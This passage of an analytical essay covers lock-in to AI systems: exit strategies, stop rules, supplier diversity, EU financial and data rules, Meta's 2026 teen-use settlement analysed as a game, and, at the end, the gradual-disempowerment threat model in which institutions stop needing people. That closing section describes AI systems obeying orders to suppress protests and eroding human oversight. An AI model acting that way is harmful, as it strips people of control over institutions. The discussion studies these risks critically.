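Yearly measurements can warn an organisation that it is becoming dependent on an AI system, but they don't give it a way to leave. The technology policy researcher David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why people tend to act too late. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

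Because Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve this problem, he advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct without losing much. If nobody knows what a correction would cost, they should prefer the option with low fixed costs, because they will have less money sunk in it. He listed four signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the American space shuttle. He acknowledged that small, flexible units give up economies of scale.

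He also described how planners can create the demand they are preparing for. Energy planners build extra power stations in case demand grows, demand then grows as consumers get used to plentiful electricity, and the planners seem to have been right. This resembles the predictions that come true because a platform acts on them.

Genus and Stirling report that some critics think Collingridge distinguished too sharply between the early and late stages of a technology, since people can keep correcting it as it spreads. That is encouraging for anyone adopting an AI system, because the decisions that create dependence don't all come at once. An organisation first chooses what the system will maximise, then how much work to give it, how much skill to keep, which suppliers to use and who may stop it.

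### What the system maximises

The commercial case for engagement ranking is strong. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on the workshop of ranking experts that Milli and colleagues cite. Several platforms represented at the workshop had kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it. In the 2020 election experiment, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. On Twitter, a group that had kept the chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

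A platform can also add other signals to its engagement predictions, instead of ranking posts only by engagement or in chronological order. One is a quality rating, which scores the post itself and is the same for every viewer. Another is a survey that asks users whether a particular post was worth their time.

Ranking content partly by quality often reduces usage at first, but usage later recovers. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in a group without the change. Facebook did the reverse and removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

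Such reversals are unusual. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later workshop where experts from 15 platforms agreed that a change's short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 tests. Changes to content quality were one of the few exceptions. Typical tests last between three days and three months, so a platform could easily reject a quality rating before its benefits had made up for the initial loss. If a platform includes quality ratings from the beginning, its managers never have to approve that temporary loss.

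Surveys are more direct, but few people answer them. The Chinese video company Kuaishou shows a one-question survey on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those surveys get a click (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). That is at most about one answer per 10,000 views. A research platform for news also got very little response to its weekly surveys, according to *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025).

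Platforms therefore train models to predict what users would have answered. One platform at the first workshop reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain only about 4% of the variation. Even so, when Kuaishou handled survey answers separately in training, watch time rose by about half a percent and the share of dissatisfied answers fell by around 1%, though the company ran this test itself and for only seven days. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that surveys help platforms keep their users, although several platforms said that at least one of their surveys did.

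*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the best independent estimate of how much use platforms lose when they stop ranking purely for engagement. In the experiment, a browser extension gave 9,386 people either the ordinary feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternatives, which, for example, favoured constructive posts or added reliable news. Over six months, the alternatives reduced use by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and increased it by 19 on X. Hostility between supporters of the two American parties fell slightly, by 0.027 standard deviations, but users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and creators were still posting for the ordinary rankings. Still, the losses in use were tiny compared with those from a chronological feed, which suggests that a platform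 can move some way from pure engagement ranking without losing much use.

These signals can lose their value over time. Most posts pass a test like "worth your time", and a company can reword the question until the answers suit it. Models that predict survey answers also rely partly on engagement data, so they can drift back towards rewarding whatever gets clicks. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a temporary campaign to promote social good changed what users did on a platform. The recommender learned from that behaviour, and the platform was more engaging even after the campaign ended. A platform therefore has to keep checking how its safeguards affect what the recommender learns.

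### How much work to move and how much skill to keep

The office that processes 1,000 applications a day could hand all of them to an AI system from the start, or begin with a fifth. Suppose the system wrongly rejects 1% of applications and nobody notices for 100 working days. If it handles everything, it wrongly rejects 1,000 people. If it handles a fifth, it wrongly rejects 200, and the office still has staff and procedures for the rest.

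Going slowly delays the benefit. If full use would save €1 million a year, moving a fifth of the work each year would forgo €2 million in savings before the last step. Moving a fifth each quarter would forgo only €0.5 million but leave less time between steps to notice faults.

The office should also choose carefully which fifth to move. Applicants have little reason to adapt to a system that reads one application in five at random, just as creators have little reason to adapt to a test on 1% of users. Moving every application of one type, or from one region, would let the office see how those applicants respond.

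Small steps don't prevent lock-in by themselves. The political scientist Charles Lindblom, who influenced Collingridge, pointed out that small changes can add up to a large one. An office that takes five easy steps and never considers reversing any of them will end up as dependent as one that moved everything on the first day. For each step, the plan needs to state what result would lead the office to go back.

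Suppose the office has moved everything and now needs 40 people, who each handle 25 cases a day with AI. It also needs a fallback capacity of 35%, or 350 cases a day, for urgent cases. It has this capacity if 35 of the staff can each still do 10 cases a day by hand. To stay in practice, each of the 35 might work by hand one day in ten. Each then finishes 15 fewer cases that day, so the office loses about 52 cases a day on average and has to employ about two more people to compensate.

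In medicine, working without the software would harm some patients. If it helps as much as it seemed to at the Polish colonoscopy centres, doctors who switched it off for a tenth of their examinations would miss adenomas in about 3 more patients out of every 1,000. Examining each patient unaided first and then checking with the software may be better, although it takes longer.

Nobody knows how much practice without AI is enough. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial suggests that experienced staff may need little, but new staff probably need a period without AI at the start. Practice days are easy to cancel in a busy month, and staff may use AI during them anyway. Switch-off rehearsals can reveal both problems.

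### A second supplier

An organisation that gives some of its work to a second AI supplier can move the rest more quickly if the first one fails, raises its prices or turns out to be doing harm. It also has a stronger bargaining position. However, it pays two sets of fees, tests two systems and loses any volume discount.

It also has to keep its records, including staff corrections to the system's output, in a format that both suppliers can read. A new supplier would need those corrections to adapt its model. This is easiest to ask for before signing the first contract, while the supplier is still trying to win the customer.

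A second supplier becomes less useful if the organisation neglects it. Staff write their instructions for the main system and stop updating those for the other, until switching would mean starting almost from scratch. Two suppliers may also rent the same underlying model, in which case one failure stops both. An organisation can check for these problems by asking each supplier whose model it uses and by sending a few percent of its ordinary cases through the second system every week.

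### Who can stop the system, and when permission ends

A stop rule states in advance which result will halt a system, who will halt it and what happens to the work. For example, the office could check 200 randomly chosen decisions a month and return new cases to staff if more than 2% are wrong. An expiry date ends permission to use the system unless somebody renews it. The people who want to continue then have to make the case for it, rather than leaving those who want to stop to argue against it.

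Both are easiest to agree on before anyone's income depends on the system. When Stepanov's team proposed its fix at Facebook, Zuckerberg would not accept a material drop in the metric that the ranking was built to raise. Someone writing a rule in 2017, before that metric existed, would have had less reason to protect the metric.

The expiry date has to come while the person deciding is still willing to make a change. In the game between a platform and its creators, a manager who looks five years ahead is already unwilling to change the rankings once one year has passed, so an expiry date at three years would be too late. Either that manager has to decide within the first year, or someone with a longer horizon has to make the decision.

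Stop rules also produce false alarms. If the office's true error rate is an acceptable 1%, the rate in a monthly sample of 200 will still exceed 2% by chance about one month in twenty. That gives the office a nearly even chance of at least one needless stop in a year. Requiring two bad months in a row cuts that chance to about 3%, but people harmed by a real fault then wait a month longer for the stop. A rule that stops a quality rating at the first fall in use would have ended YouTube's change after three weeks.

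Managers may raise the threshold whenever the system comes close to it, and renewal may become a formality. Collingridge saw a similar danger in monitoring by people who cannot form an independent view of the technology. The person who applies the rule should therefore not depend on the system for their budget or bonus, and managers should record any change to the threshold and the reason for it.

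### What an exit option is worth

Precautions such as manual practice and a second supplier work like insurance, because an organisation pays every year for something it may never need. Suppose keeping an exit ready costs an insurer €2 million a year. If it has to leave its AI system, this will cost €60 million unprepared and €15 million prepared, so preparation saves €45 million. If the chance of having to leave is 10% a year, the expected saving is

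0.10 × (60 − 15) = €4.5 million a year.

After upkeep, the insurer is €2.5 million a year better off on average. The upkeep pays for itself if the yearly chance of leaving is above 2/45, or about 4.4%.

The calculation assumes that the exit plan will work. If the insurer has neglected the plan and it now cuts the cost of exit only to €40 million, the expected saving falls to €2 million, which just covers the upkeep. Greater dependence makes the upkeep more worthwhile. If an unprepared exit would cost €90 million because the insurer has lost more of its staff, and a prepared exit still costs €15 million, the upkeep is worthwhile when the chance of having to exit is above only 2.7%.

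The calculation also covers only forced exits. Suppose the insurer discovers a fault that will cost it €30 million if it keeps the system. Without a prepared exit, it would bear that loss because leaving would cost €60 million, but with one it would leave for €15 million. Preparing an exit can therefore make it worthwhile to leave over faults that are serious but not ruinous, and these may be more common than forced exits.

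The chance of having to leave is the least reliable number here, because hardly any organisation has enough experience to estimate it. But an insurer only has to judge whether that chance is clearly above or below 4.4%. The chance includes leaving because of a dispute with the supplier, a bankruptcy, a new law or a serious fault.

An insurer may also reasonably decline to pay for an exit that the public needs. If the chance of needing the exit is 3%, the insurer's expected saving is €1.35 million, which is less than the upkeep. But suppose an unprepared exit would also cost customers €30 million more than a prepared one, for example through late payments. With those costs included, the expected saving is 3% of €75 million, or €2.25 million, and the exit is worth keeping. The customers' costs are an externality, which gives lawmakers a reason to make exit plans compulsory.

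### What the rules already require

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is in force for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Article 28 says that firms "shall put in place exit strategies" for technology services that support critical or important functions (Springlex, 2022). These strategies must take into account the risk that the supplier fails, among other risks. They must also be comprehensive, documented, sufficiently tested and periodically reviewed, according to *What you need to build for your DORA Article 28 exit strategy*, a guide by Codekeeper, which sells such services.

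DORA also lets European authorities designate a technology supplier as critical and oversee it directly. Before designating a supplier, they have to consider whether customers have any real alternative and how hard it would be to move their data and work elsewhere, according to the text on EUR-Lex. The overseer also assesses whether data and applications are portable enough for customers to use their right to leave.

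A critical supplier that refuses to provide information or allow an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months, which adds up to less than two days' turnover. The same penalty applies if the supplier won't report what it has done about the overseer's recommendations, but not if it reports that it has done nothing.

DORA's exit duty is about leaving a supplier, so an insurer could probably meet it by switching to another company's AI system, without keeping anyone who can assess a claim by hand.

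The EU's Data Act, which is in force (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854*, 2023), helps customers in any industry switch between providers of cloud and other data processing services. Most of its duties have applied since 12 September 2025 (BIPT, the Belgian telecoms regulator, *Application of the Data Act*). Contracts must let customers move to another provider within a 30-day transition period (Particle.news, *EU Data Act Takes Effect, Forcing Easier Cloud Switching*). For now, providers may charge only the direct cost of switching. From 12 January 2027, they may charge nothing (Article 29, in Prighter, *Switching between data processing services*).

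Suppliers have already found ways to weaken this right. According to Mondaq, some large suppliers insist that customers who leave early pay the fees for the rest of a fixed term, and others now bill a year in advance. National regulators have not yet decided whether the Act allows these practices. Even when switching is free, customers still bear the cost of adapting to a new system, which may be much larger than the supplier's charge would have been.

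The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published an AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It is voluntary, but it is more relevant to lock-in because it covers the AI system itself. It calls for organisations to have procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely, and to assign people responsibility for deactivating a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. It sets no minimum for the work an organisation must still be able to do after a system is shut down.

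### When commitment is worth more than a way out

All these precautions have drawbacks, and an organisation that took them all might get little benefit from AI. If a system is clearly better than the old method, each month of slow rollout leaves people with worse service. A small charity that uses AI to draft its newsletter needs no second supplier, because it could go back to writing the newsletter itself within a day.

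Sometimes a system needs commitment to work. Intel built factories for chips that computer makers didn't yet want, and a more cautious company might never have created the market. Commitment matters in the platform game too. Suppose the platform announces that it will rank content by quality but keeps the right to stop, and creators think there is a 40% chance that quality ranking will be in use during the coming year. A creator would average 4 + 7 × 0.4 = 6.8 points by making quality content and 10 − 5 × 0.4 = 8 by staying with engagement content. Creators therefore stay with engagement content, and the trial fails because the platform could so easily reverse it.

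The platform could avoid this by guaranteeing the new ranking for a year. Creators who believed the guarantee would expect 11 points from quality content and 5 from engagement content, so they would switch to quality content. The platform would have to keep the new ranking even if the first months went badly, but it could reconsider at the end of the year.

Such promises are riskier when the harms are unknown. A platform that guarantees a ranking for ten years creates Collingridge's dilemma by contract, since it will probably discover the worst effects while still bound. The length of a commitment should therefore depend on how long other people need to recover what they invest in adapting. A creator who has to learn a new style may need a year, while a hospital that rebuilds its wards around a system may need ten.

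## Getting out once both sides are locked in

An organisation that has kept no way out of a harmful system can still leave it, but rarely alone. In the game between a platform and its creators, a platform that moved alone lost 4 points in the first year, and the loss grew the longer it waited. Both sides could move together, or an outside party such as a court could make staying worse than leaving. Competitors make both solutions harder, because a rival that doesn't change can take users from one that does.

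### Why a rival can undo an exit

Suppose two platforms compete for the same teenagers, and each can choose whether to restrict how long teenagers use it. The table gives invented yearly payoffs, with the first platform's payoff listed first.

| | Second platform unrestricted | Second platform restricts use |
|---|---|---|
| First platform unrestricted | 10, 10 | 12, 6 |
| First platform restricts use | 6, 12 | 9, 9 |

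If both platforms restrict use, each falls only from 10 points to 9. If only one restricts use, teenagers move to the other, so the first falls to 6 and its rival rises to 12. Each platform therefore scores higher without restrictions, whatever its rival does. In the earlier game, quality ranking was stable once both sides had moved to it, but here a joint move would soon end because either platform could gain 3 points by lifting its restrictions.

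A regulator could charge any platform that leaves use unrestricted. The charge has to exceed 4 points to make a platform act while its rival does not, since only then is 10 minus the charge less than 6. Once the rival has acted, a charge above 3 is enough. The platforms could also sign a binding contract that takes effect only when both have signed. Any charge above 1 point would persuade them to sign, because each would get 9 points under the contract and 10 minus the charge without it.

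But the contract loses this advantage if one platform has already restricted use unconditionally. Its rival then gets 12 points minus the charge for as long as it refuses to sign, and a charge of 2 points won't be enough to make it sign.

### What Meta agreed to in August 2026

US states tried to change the whole social media industry when they settled their case against Meta over teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook. They had accused the company of designing its apps to ensnare young people and of misleading the public about the risks. Meta denied this and settled without admitting wrongdoing, less than ten days into the trial in Oakland. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement the same day, 26 August, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), which examines the court documents. The states can seek to hold Meta in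 contempt of court if it breaks the terms, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in Hürriyet Daily News' *Meta settlement puts social media industry on notice* (2026).

Some of the new settings apply automatically to under-18s, while Meta only has to offer others:

| Feature | Starting point for under-18s | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time | Two hours across both apps combined | Only a parent can relax it |
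| Night | No access from midnight to 6 a.m., except to messages and settings | Only a parent can relax it |
| Like counts | Hidden | Only a parent can show them |
| Feed | Personalised | The teenager can choose a chronological feed, or a parent can require one |
| Autoplay | On | The teenager can switch it off, or a parent can require this |

Messages don't count towards the two hours, and neither do videos of at least 22 minutes. Meta also has to mute most notifications at night and during school hours. It must interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again when their total for the day reaches 60 and 90 minutes.

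The two-hour limit is generous and will probably affect only a minority of heavy users. Instagram's internal milestone for 2026, which jurors in Los Angeles saw, was 46 minutes a day per user, though teenagers may spend longer than average and the limit also covers Facebook.

The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement with Meta to Protect Kids* confirms that the settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. That makes 51 attorneys general. Meta counts 52 because it includes Texas, which made a separate agreement, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Florida and New Mexico did not join.

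It is too early to judge the effects. Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the interruptions and the chronological option, and until late February 2027 for the time limit and night block. An independent auditor, chosen jointly by Meta and the states and paid by Meta, will report on compliance every year for five years. The first public summary will appear in late 2027 at the earliest. Most of the terms last ten years, but the time limit and night block last only five unless Meta's rivals adopt similar ones.

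### A payment that depends on competitors

Meta (2026) says it will pay about $12.7 billion over ten years regardless, and about $5.3 billion more if its competitors follow. These figures appear to include Texas. The main settlement alone is at most $17.2 billion, of which about $5 billion is conditional.

The states receive the conditional part only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap all accept similar time limits, night blocks and age checks. They can do so through a settlement, under a law, or voluntarily with an auditor's certificate. Rivals with yearly profits above $10 billion must also owe the states a matching sum. Meta's own summary leaves out Snap and links half the money to YouTube's payment and half to TikTok's.

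If the rivals join, Meta's own limits tighten to 60 minutes per app and a night block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., both lasting ten years. A teenager who splits two hours equally between Instagram and Facebook would keep the same allowance, but one who uses only Instagram would lose half of it.

These terms reduce the risk of moving first. Meta doesn't have to adopt the strictest limits while its rivals have none, and it can drop the time limit and night block after five years if its rivals never join. If a participating state gives a rival softer terms on time limits, age checks or audits, the state has to soften Meta's to match. This also makes it harder for a rival to bargain for a lenient deal, because the state would have to weaken Meta's agreement too.

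None of the $5.3 billion would go to TikTok, YouTube or Snap. It mainly gives the states an incentive to bring those rivals in, because they would then get about 40% more money. The states can pressure the rivals with lawsuits, which correspond to the charge in the game. But Meta has accepted its first set of limits unconditionally, so a rival that holds out can gain some of Meta's teenage users in the meantime. The states may therefore need the larger charge.

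Meta keeps the money if its rivals refuse, so the payment also gives it a financial reason to hope they do. Meta must expect to gain more than $5.3 billion from industry-wide limits, or think them unlikely, or have accepted the condition mainly to end the trial. If it put the chance of such limits at 20%, the conditional part would cost it about $1.1 billion on average.

None of this money works like a Pigouvian tax, because Meta owes the same guaranteed sum however long teenagers spend on its apps. That sum averages $1.27 billion a year, or about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta's shares rose 1% on the day of the settlement. Any change in teenagers' use will have to come from the limits.

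### How competitors have responded

TikTok, YouTube and Snap said nothing publicly at first, as Mekelburg, Griffin and Levine reported in *Meta's campaign on teen safeguards puts TikTok, YouTube, Snap on back foot*. About a month later, TikTok settled with Alabama. Its product concessions looked similar to Meta's and sometimes used identical wording, according to Keller (2026) in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*. Alabama receives $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok.

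This responds to Meta's move but doesn't complete the joint move, because YouTube and Snap would also have to accept similar limits before Meta's stricter terms applied. Meta's conditional payment gives the states a reason to bring in other companies, while TikTok's gives Alabama a reason to persuade other states to accept a deal with TikTok, perhaps on terms they would otherwise have rejected. Keller found gaps between the two companies' safety terms. If TikTok's are less strict on the points that Meta's matching clause covers, Alabama may have to loosen Meta's agreement, and the two deals could then weaken each other.

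### Objections from both directions

Some critics think the settlement requires too little of Meta. Critics told the Anadolu Agency that it leaves a central driver of engagement in place, because Meta can keep its personalised recommendations, its targeted advertising and the algorithms behind its main feeds. Danielle Citron, a law professor, called the changes "weak sauce" and said rivals might accept them because they wouldn't give up much. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, dismissed the money as "peanuts", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*.

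The complaint about recommendations is well founded, because a time limit reduces exposure to a feed without changing which content the feed promotes. Instagram creators will still make content for the same ranking system, and most of their audience is adult. But a ban on personalisation would not necessarily have been better, because the chronological feeds in the 2020 election experiment contained a lot of untrustworthy content.

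Meta says it can't solve the problem alone. "When teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another," it wrote in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026). It told reporters that the best answer would have been a law from Congress binding every platform, though it had lobbied against the Kids Online Safety Act, a leading bill of this kind. Teenagers bring in less than 1% of Meta's revenue, at most about $2 billion a year, so it could probably have afforded the direct loss from acting earlier, but it would also have risked losing future adult users to its rivals.

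Others object to using a settlement to set rules for an industry. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out in NPR's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point' for reining in Big Tech* (2026) that such rules normally come from Congress or a regulatory agency. In a settlement, a company and its opponents negotiate terms that also affect people outside the talks. Keller describes the conditional payment as a bounty for imposing rules on competitors, and found no precedent for it. A time limit that does little harm to Meta could do far more to a competitor with a younger audience. That may be acceptable if the limit protects teenagers, but a dominant company should not be the one to decide.

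The First Amendment also restricts what American lawmakers can impose on platforms. Vincent Joralemon, a legal expert at Berkeley, called the settlement "a clever workaround" for it. Courts have begun to narrow the companies' legal protection. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed claims about Meta's design to proceed despite Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. In August a federal judge ruled that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech.

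The settlement also burdens adults. Meta has to check the age of every user in the participating states and treat new users it hasn't assessed within 14 days as teenagers. Within a year, commercial age-checking methods must mistake no more than 10% of users aged 16 and 17 for adults, and no more than 3% of those aged 13 to 15. Meta can meet these targets by treating borderline cases as minors, but some of those users will be young adults.

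The objections to the method would be stronger if the alternative were a prompt and careful law, but Congress has not passed one. In the meantime, a flawed settlement may still protect some teenagers, though it's a poor model for problems in which the states have money at stake and nobody represents the affected users.

### Verdicts, a state that held out and the European cases

The states' threat was credible partly because Meta had already lost twice in court that year. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded one young woman $6 million. The companies said they would appeal. Meta takes in that much in about 15 minutes, so the award alone changed little. But thousands of similar suits were pending, and 3,000 awards of that size would total $18 billion.

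New Mexico sued separately and went to trial. On 24 March a jury found 75,000 violations of state consumer law and imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 for each. On 6 August the court ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to reduce the continuing harm, and limited under-18 accounts to 90 hours a month, PPC Land reports. That averages three hours a day, compared with two under the settlement. Because the limit is monthly, a teenager can use many of those hours in a single weekend.

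If New Mexico's awards survive any appeals, the state will receive $942 million. The settlement guarantees New Jersey, which has several times as many people, about $525 million. States can therefore also gain by holding out, though New Mexico risked losing at trial and getting nothing.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover under the Digital Services Act. Based on Meta's 2025 revenue, its maximum fine would be about $12 billion, almost as much as the American settlement guarantees over ten years. On 10 July 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings that Instagram and Facebook break the Act through addictive design, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. Of these, the settlement automatically restricts only notifications, though it lets teenagers opt out of autoplay and personalisation.

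Preliminary findings are not a final decision, and Meta can contest them. The European route deals with rivals better in principle, because the same law covers every very large platform. The Commission has also acted against TikTok's feed, but it still proceeds company by company. If one platform has to change a year before another, it will spend that year competing against a platform that hasn't changed.

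### Leaving in stages and paying those who lose

Courts are poorly suited to dealing with a single organisation that can no longer work without its AI system. The organisation needs time to rebuild what it has lost. The office that processes 1,000 applications a day, for example, has only 25 people who can each handle 10 a day by hand. To stop using AI altogether, it has to train 75 more. Each round of training takes 18 months, so it could train all 75 at once in that time, or 25 at a time over four and a half years.

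Suppose the AI system wrongly rejects 1% of the applications it handles, and leave aside people's own mistakes. If the office trains all the newcomers in a single 18-month round while the 25 trained people work by hand, the system handles 750 applications a day and wrongly rejects about 2,800 people. If the office trains 25 people at a time, the system's daily share falls from 750 to 500 and then 250, but wrong rejections add up to about 5,600. The slower exit is easier on the office, since each experienced person teaches only one newcomer at first instead of three, but it leads to about 2,800 more wrong rejections.

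OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o was a different kind of staged exit, which gave the company time to improve the replacements. Staging works less well when two practices depend on each other. In the organisation with extremely long working hours, for example, a plan to change the hours before the project prices would probably have failed.

Helping the people who adapted can speed up an exit. In the original game, creators hesitate to make quality content because they would earn only 4 points if the platform kept ranking by engagement. Suppose the platform guarantees at least 10 points to any creator who switches to quality content. If it changes its ranking, those creators earn 11 and it pays nothing. If it keeps ranking by engagement, it owes each of them 6 points. The guarantee therefore protects creators and makes the platform's announcement that it will change its ranking believable. In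 practice, the platform would have to exclude creators who made worthless content just to collect the payment.

Dependent users also need help, and money can't replace an attachment or a habit. The settlement allows the states to spend Meta's payments on services such as crisis lines, after-school programmes and mental health care for young people, but doesn't require it. These services could give teenagers something to do with the hours they no longer spend online.

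Burgelman's study of Intel offers some evidence of how a company can loosen its own lock-in. When cheap computers changed the payoffs, Intel released its Celeron chip without needing its competitors to agree, because not changing had become riskier. But the Celeron still tied Intel to personal computers, and its communications business won support as a way to help the existing business. A proposal that supports the main business is easier to approve than one that threatens it, but it may leave the company dependent on that business.

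### How exits fail

Users may move to a substitute. In the 2020 experiment, Instagram users who got the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, while Facebook users who got it shifted towards Instagram. Under Meta's settlement, the limits would not count as industry-wide until every service that had grown large enough with American teenagers, including new rivals, adopted them. But this rule excludes video games and AI chatbots, so a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram could switch to a companion chatbot even if every social media company had signed.

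Australia banned under-16s from social media in 2025, applying one rule to all the major platforms at once. Meta said in August 2026 that it had removed access from 756,000 Australian accounts it judged to belong to under-16s. The number of closed accounts doesn't show where their owners went. To know whether an exit has worked, a regulator needs to measure teenagers' total time online and their well-being, not just their time on the restricted apps.

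Substitution can also happen within one company. Because long videos don't count towards the two-hour limit, Meta has an incentive to move teenagers from short clips to longer ones. The settlement forbids Meta from suggesting long videos when a teenager reaches the limit, but its recommender could still learn to show more of them earlier in the evening.

Another danger is that Meta follows the rules but changes little. It has to offer teenagers a chronological feed every 90 days, unless they turn the reminder off, and it must not favour either answer. That should work better than the break reminder that teenagers had to find for themselves, but most may still choose the personalised feed. The auditor checks whether Meta keeps to the terms, which is easier to establish than whether teenagers are better off. Meta must also give the auditor data on how well the interruptions work, and document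 its reasons if it decides against improving them. Those records could become a small version of the log of refused fixes.

Finally, the old objective can return under a new name. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" still rewarded angry comments, and OpenAI's "healthy engagement" still takes account of return visits. An auditor could test for this by ranking the same 1,000 posts under the old and new objectives. If 95 of the top 100 posts were the same, the platform would have renamed its objective without changing it much.

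Meta's settlement leaves the company free to choose what its main feeds maximise. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap haven't all adopted similar limits by early 2032, Meta can also remove the time limit and the night block.

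## When whole societies depend on AI systems

Most of the exits described so far needed somebody outside the arrangement, such as the states and courts that acted against Meta. These outsiders could act because they didn't need Meta's ranking to do their own work. If courts, regulators and voters come to rely on AI systems, they may be less able to make anyone else stop using one.

Suppose a regulator checks AI developers' safety reports, and its staff miss 10% of serious faults. The developers' own reviewers also miss 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of faults get past both. Then both sides start using the same AI model, which misses only 5%. Each side has become more accurate, but they now miss the same faults, so 5% get past both. If the model turns out to be harmful, the regulator has to order the withdrawal of a system it needs for its own work. The regulator might catch more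 faults by using a different model from the developers', but it would still be unable to work without AI.

### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
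2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. They also influence them simply by being needed, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some systems already reward harmful behaviour, and organisations that use AI can pursue those rewards more effectively.
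5. Harm spreads from one system to another. For example, a company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against limits.
6. If all three systems drift away from human interests together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, possibly for good.

The argument depends most on the claim that people have influence because institutions need them. States rely on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, which has given governments a reason to educate people and extend their rights. Suppose a state gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. A policy that puts a tenth of them out of work costs it about 8% of its revenue. If taxes on AI companies' profits later supply 90% of the revenue, and people only 10%, the same policy costs about 1%. Citizens can still vote against it, but the finance ministry has much less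 reason to object.

Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. A government that wants to break up a peaceful protest by force needs people willing to do it, whereas an automated system might carry out the order every time. AI could also help to draft and interpret laws until they became too complex for people to understand without it. Judges would keep their authority but would need AI to interpret the law.

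Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. The parallel is only partial. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, perhaps because it already had strong institutions and kept taxing its citizens. If so, institutions are more likely to survive this kind of income if they are strong before it arrives.

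Competition could drive the change even if nobody plans it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and a government may fear falling behind another country. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of chatbot use, suggests that people will have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient, they could win even when their work fits people's values less well.

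Some remedies would only move the problem. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, people are better off, but they depend more on the state just when the state depends less on them.

This differs from the lock-in between a platform and its creators, where each side can hurt the other by leaving. At the end of gradual disempowerment, people would still depend on institutions that no longer needed them, so a strike or boycott would achieve little. The working definition of co-evolutionary lock-in also requires a feasible better state, and it is unclear whether one exists. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, or a compelling picture of how a society could use highly capable AI and keep meaningful control.

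### Whether people would notice and resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out conflict. In his view, they include only the feedback that makes matters worse and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People interpret a new technology and organise for or against it, so a trend can reverse or stop suddenly. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could by itself disrupt society before the technology arrives.

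Recent events partly support him. Users' protests brought GPT-4o back within days, and 47 US states joined a settlement that limits teenagers' use of Instagram. But both groups could apply pressure, because the users could cancel their subscriptions and the states could go to court.

Kulveit and colleagues had already considered resistance, and they argue that people may find their means of resisting weakened by the time they need them. Companies can use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and automated surveillance could help a state stop protests before they grow. This explains how resistance could fail but doesn't show that it would. Jedlička is right that a forecast of disempowerment has to account for opposition, though opposition can come too late or cause a destructive conflict.

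*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal liability of AI agents, gives a simpler answer, which is that governments can tax and redistribute any wealth that AI-run corporations accumulate, and people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) disputes how effective that power would be, arguing that each time an institution bypasses people, it gets less practice at judging for itself, until nobody has the expertise or standing to contest a decision. The paper is conceptual and imagines the world around 2049, but the mechanism resembles the insurer's loss of skill in the earlier example.

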